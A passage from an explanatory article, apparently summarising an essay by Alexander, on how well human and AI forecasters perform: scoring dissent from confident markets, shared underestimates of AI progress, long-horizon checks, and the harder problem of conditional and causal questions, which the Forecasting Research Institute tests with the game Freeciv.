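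The same adjustment would strongly reward a forecaster who had disagreed. Someone who gave Kyiv 50% would have an adjusted score of −0.56. Researchers could therefore search the existing data for questions on which the market was confident and wrong, then check which forecasters had dissented. They would also have to count how often the same forecasters dissented when the market was right.

The superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions are too few to search for surprises. Even if half had prices near 0 or 100%, and the less likely outcome had an average chance of 2.5%, we would expect fewer than one surprise. Larger samples of crowd forecasts suggest that such a search could find errors. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms, which found that forecasts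 were well calibrated overall but consistently too high or too low in some highly consequential areas.

Human and AI forecasters may share an error in predicting AI progress. According to Alexander, in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. Alexander counts this as an underestimate, and a 5% forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.90.

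One such miss proves little, but according to the same article, forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI every year, which is harder to blame on luck. Some of the experts Alexander consulted still doubted there was a problem.

### Long horizons

None of these contests tests forecasts over many years. All the questions in the spring FutureEval tournament resolved within about five months. The superforecasters' ForecastBench round was in July 2024, so by late 2026 it could test horizons of little more than two years. Tetlock had to wait 25 years to score his forecasts of nuclear proliferation.

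Until a forecasting question resolves, people can check only whether forecasters agree. Alexander asked two companies' AI systems for the probability that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. One answered 7% and the other 8.8%. A human superforecaster, asked separately, said 5% to 10%. Their agreement is evidence that they are right only if they are unlikely to share the same mistake, and nobody will know before 2040 whether they were wrong.

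### Conditional and causal questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. An official deciding whether to attack Iran would want to know how likely Iran is to close the Strait of Hormuz with and without an attack. An overall probability of closure doesn't help much with that decision.

About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and seemed not to fully understand what the conditional questions meant. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement, not a sudden jump. They thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions but would not guess whether it was better than an average smart person. The institute was preparing a new benchmark, with results due in a few months.

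Testing conditional forecasts is slow because researchers can score one only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, they need about 1,000 questions to get 100 they can score.

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what a decision would cause. Suppose a country's allies send it weapons mainly when an invasion looks likely. Invasions will then follow arms shipments more often than they follow inaction, even if the weapons deter some attackers. A forecaster who reports this pattern accurately could mislead an official into thinking that sending weapons causes invasions.

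One remedy is to make forecasts for many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI system. At least one company already does something similar, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

Checking a causal forecast requires seeing what would have happened otherwise, which is impossible for a real war. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Its researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, then compare the results with the AI's forecast. The game is much simpler than world politics, but Alexander suggests that accuracy might drop similarly in both from ordinary to conditional to causal questions.
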